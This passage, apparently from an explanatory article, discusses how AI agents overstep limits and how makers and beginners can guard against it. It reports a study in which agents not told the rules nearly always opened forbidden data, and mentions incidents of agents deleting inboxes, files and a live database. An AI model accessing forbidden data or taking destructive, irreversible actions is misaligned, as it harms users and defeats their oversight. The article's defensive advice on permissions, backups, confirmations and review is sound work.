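When the goal was missing, the agents mostly failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the rules were missing, such as which data the agent must not open, they finished as often as before but nearly always broke a rule. The agents rarely asked about limits, and the researchers estimate that complete answers to every question they did ask would have raised the share of runs that followed the rules to only 9.4%.

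These numbers do not measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. The tasks deliberately included tools that led to forbidden data, and nobody had told the agents the rules. But beginners are in much the same position, since they cannot state a rule they have never heard of.

A narrow permission, such as the read-only access that would have protected Yue's inbox, works even if the user doesn't think to set a rule and the agent doesn't apply one. But it also prevents the agent from doing some useful jobs, and a frustrated beginner may then give the agent access to everything. Makers can reduce that temptation by letting people grant access to one folder for one task.

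After Lemkin's loss, Replit announced separate databases for testing and live use, which protect even people who have never heard of the distinction. A test may still miss problems that appear only at full scale, as Yue discovered.

When an agent has to change real files, its maker can at least make the changes reversible. Instead of deleting the accountant's files, the agent could move them to a folder that empties after 30 days, but until then they would still take up the space the accountant wanted to free. A backup on another device avoids this problem, though it protects the files only if the agent cannot reach it. If the café owner's agent deleted every booking, a nightly copy would limit the loss to those made since the last copy.

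Payments and sent emails are hard to undo, so it makes sense for an agent to ask for confirmation first. Asking before every step works badly, because people stop reading the requests. If an agent makes 200 requests a week and one is harmful, reading them all at 20 seconds each takes about 67 minutes. A user who approves everything unread will be right 199 times out of 200, and each harmless approval strengthens the habit. Reading one request in ten, chosen at random, gives the user a 10% chance of catching the harmful one.

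If the agent asked for approval only before permanent deletions, and there were five of those a week, the user would spend less than two minutes a week reading the requests. Plain wording also helps, because a beginner can judge "Permanently delete 1,200 customer records?" but probably not the database command that would do it.

A second person, such as the reviewer Amazon began to require after its outage, can catch mistakes that no technical limit covers, but only if they pay attention. A beginner working alone at home has no colleague to ask.
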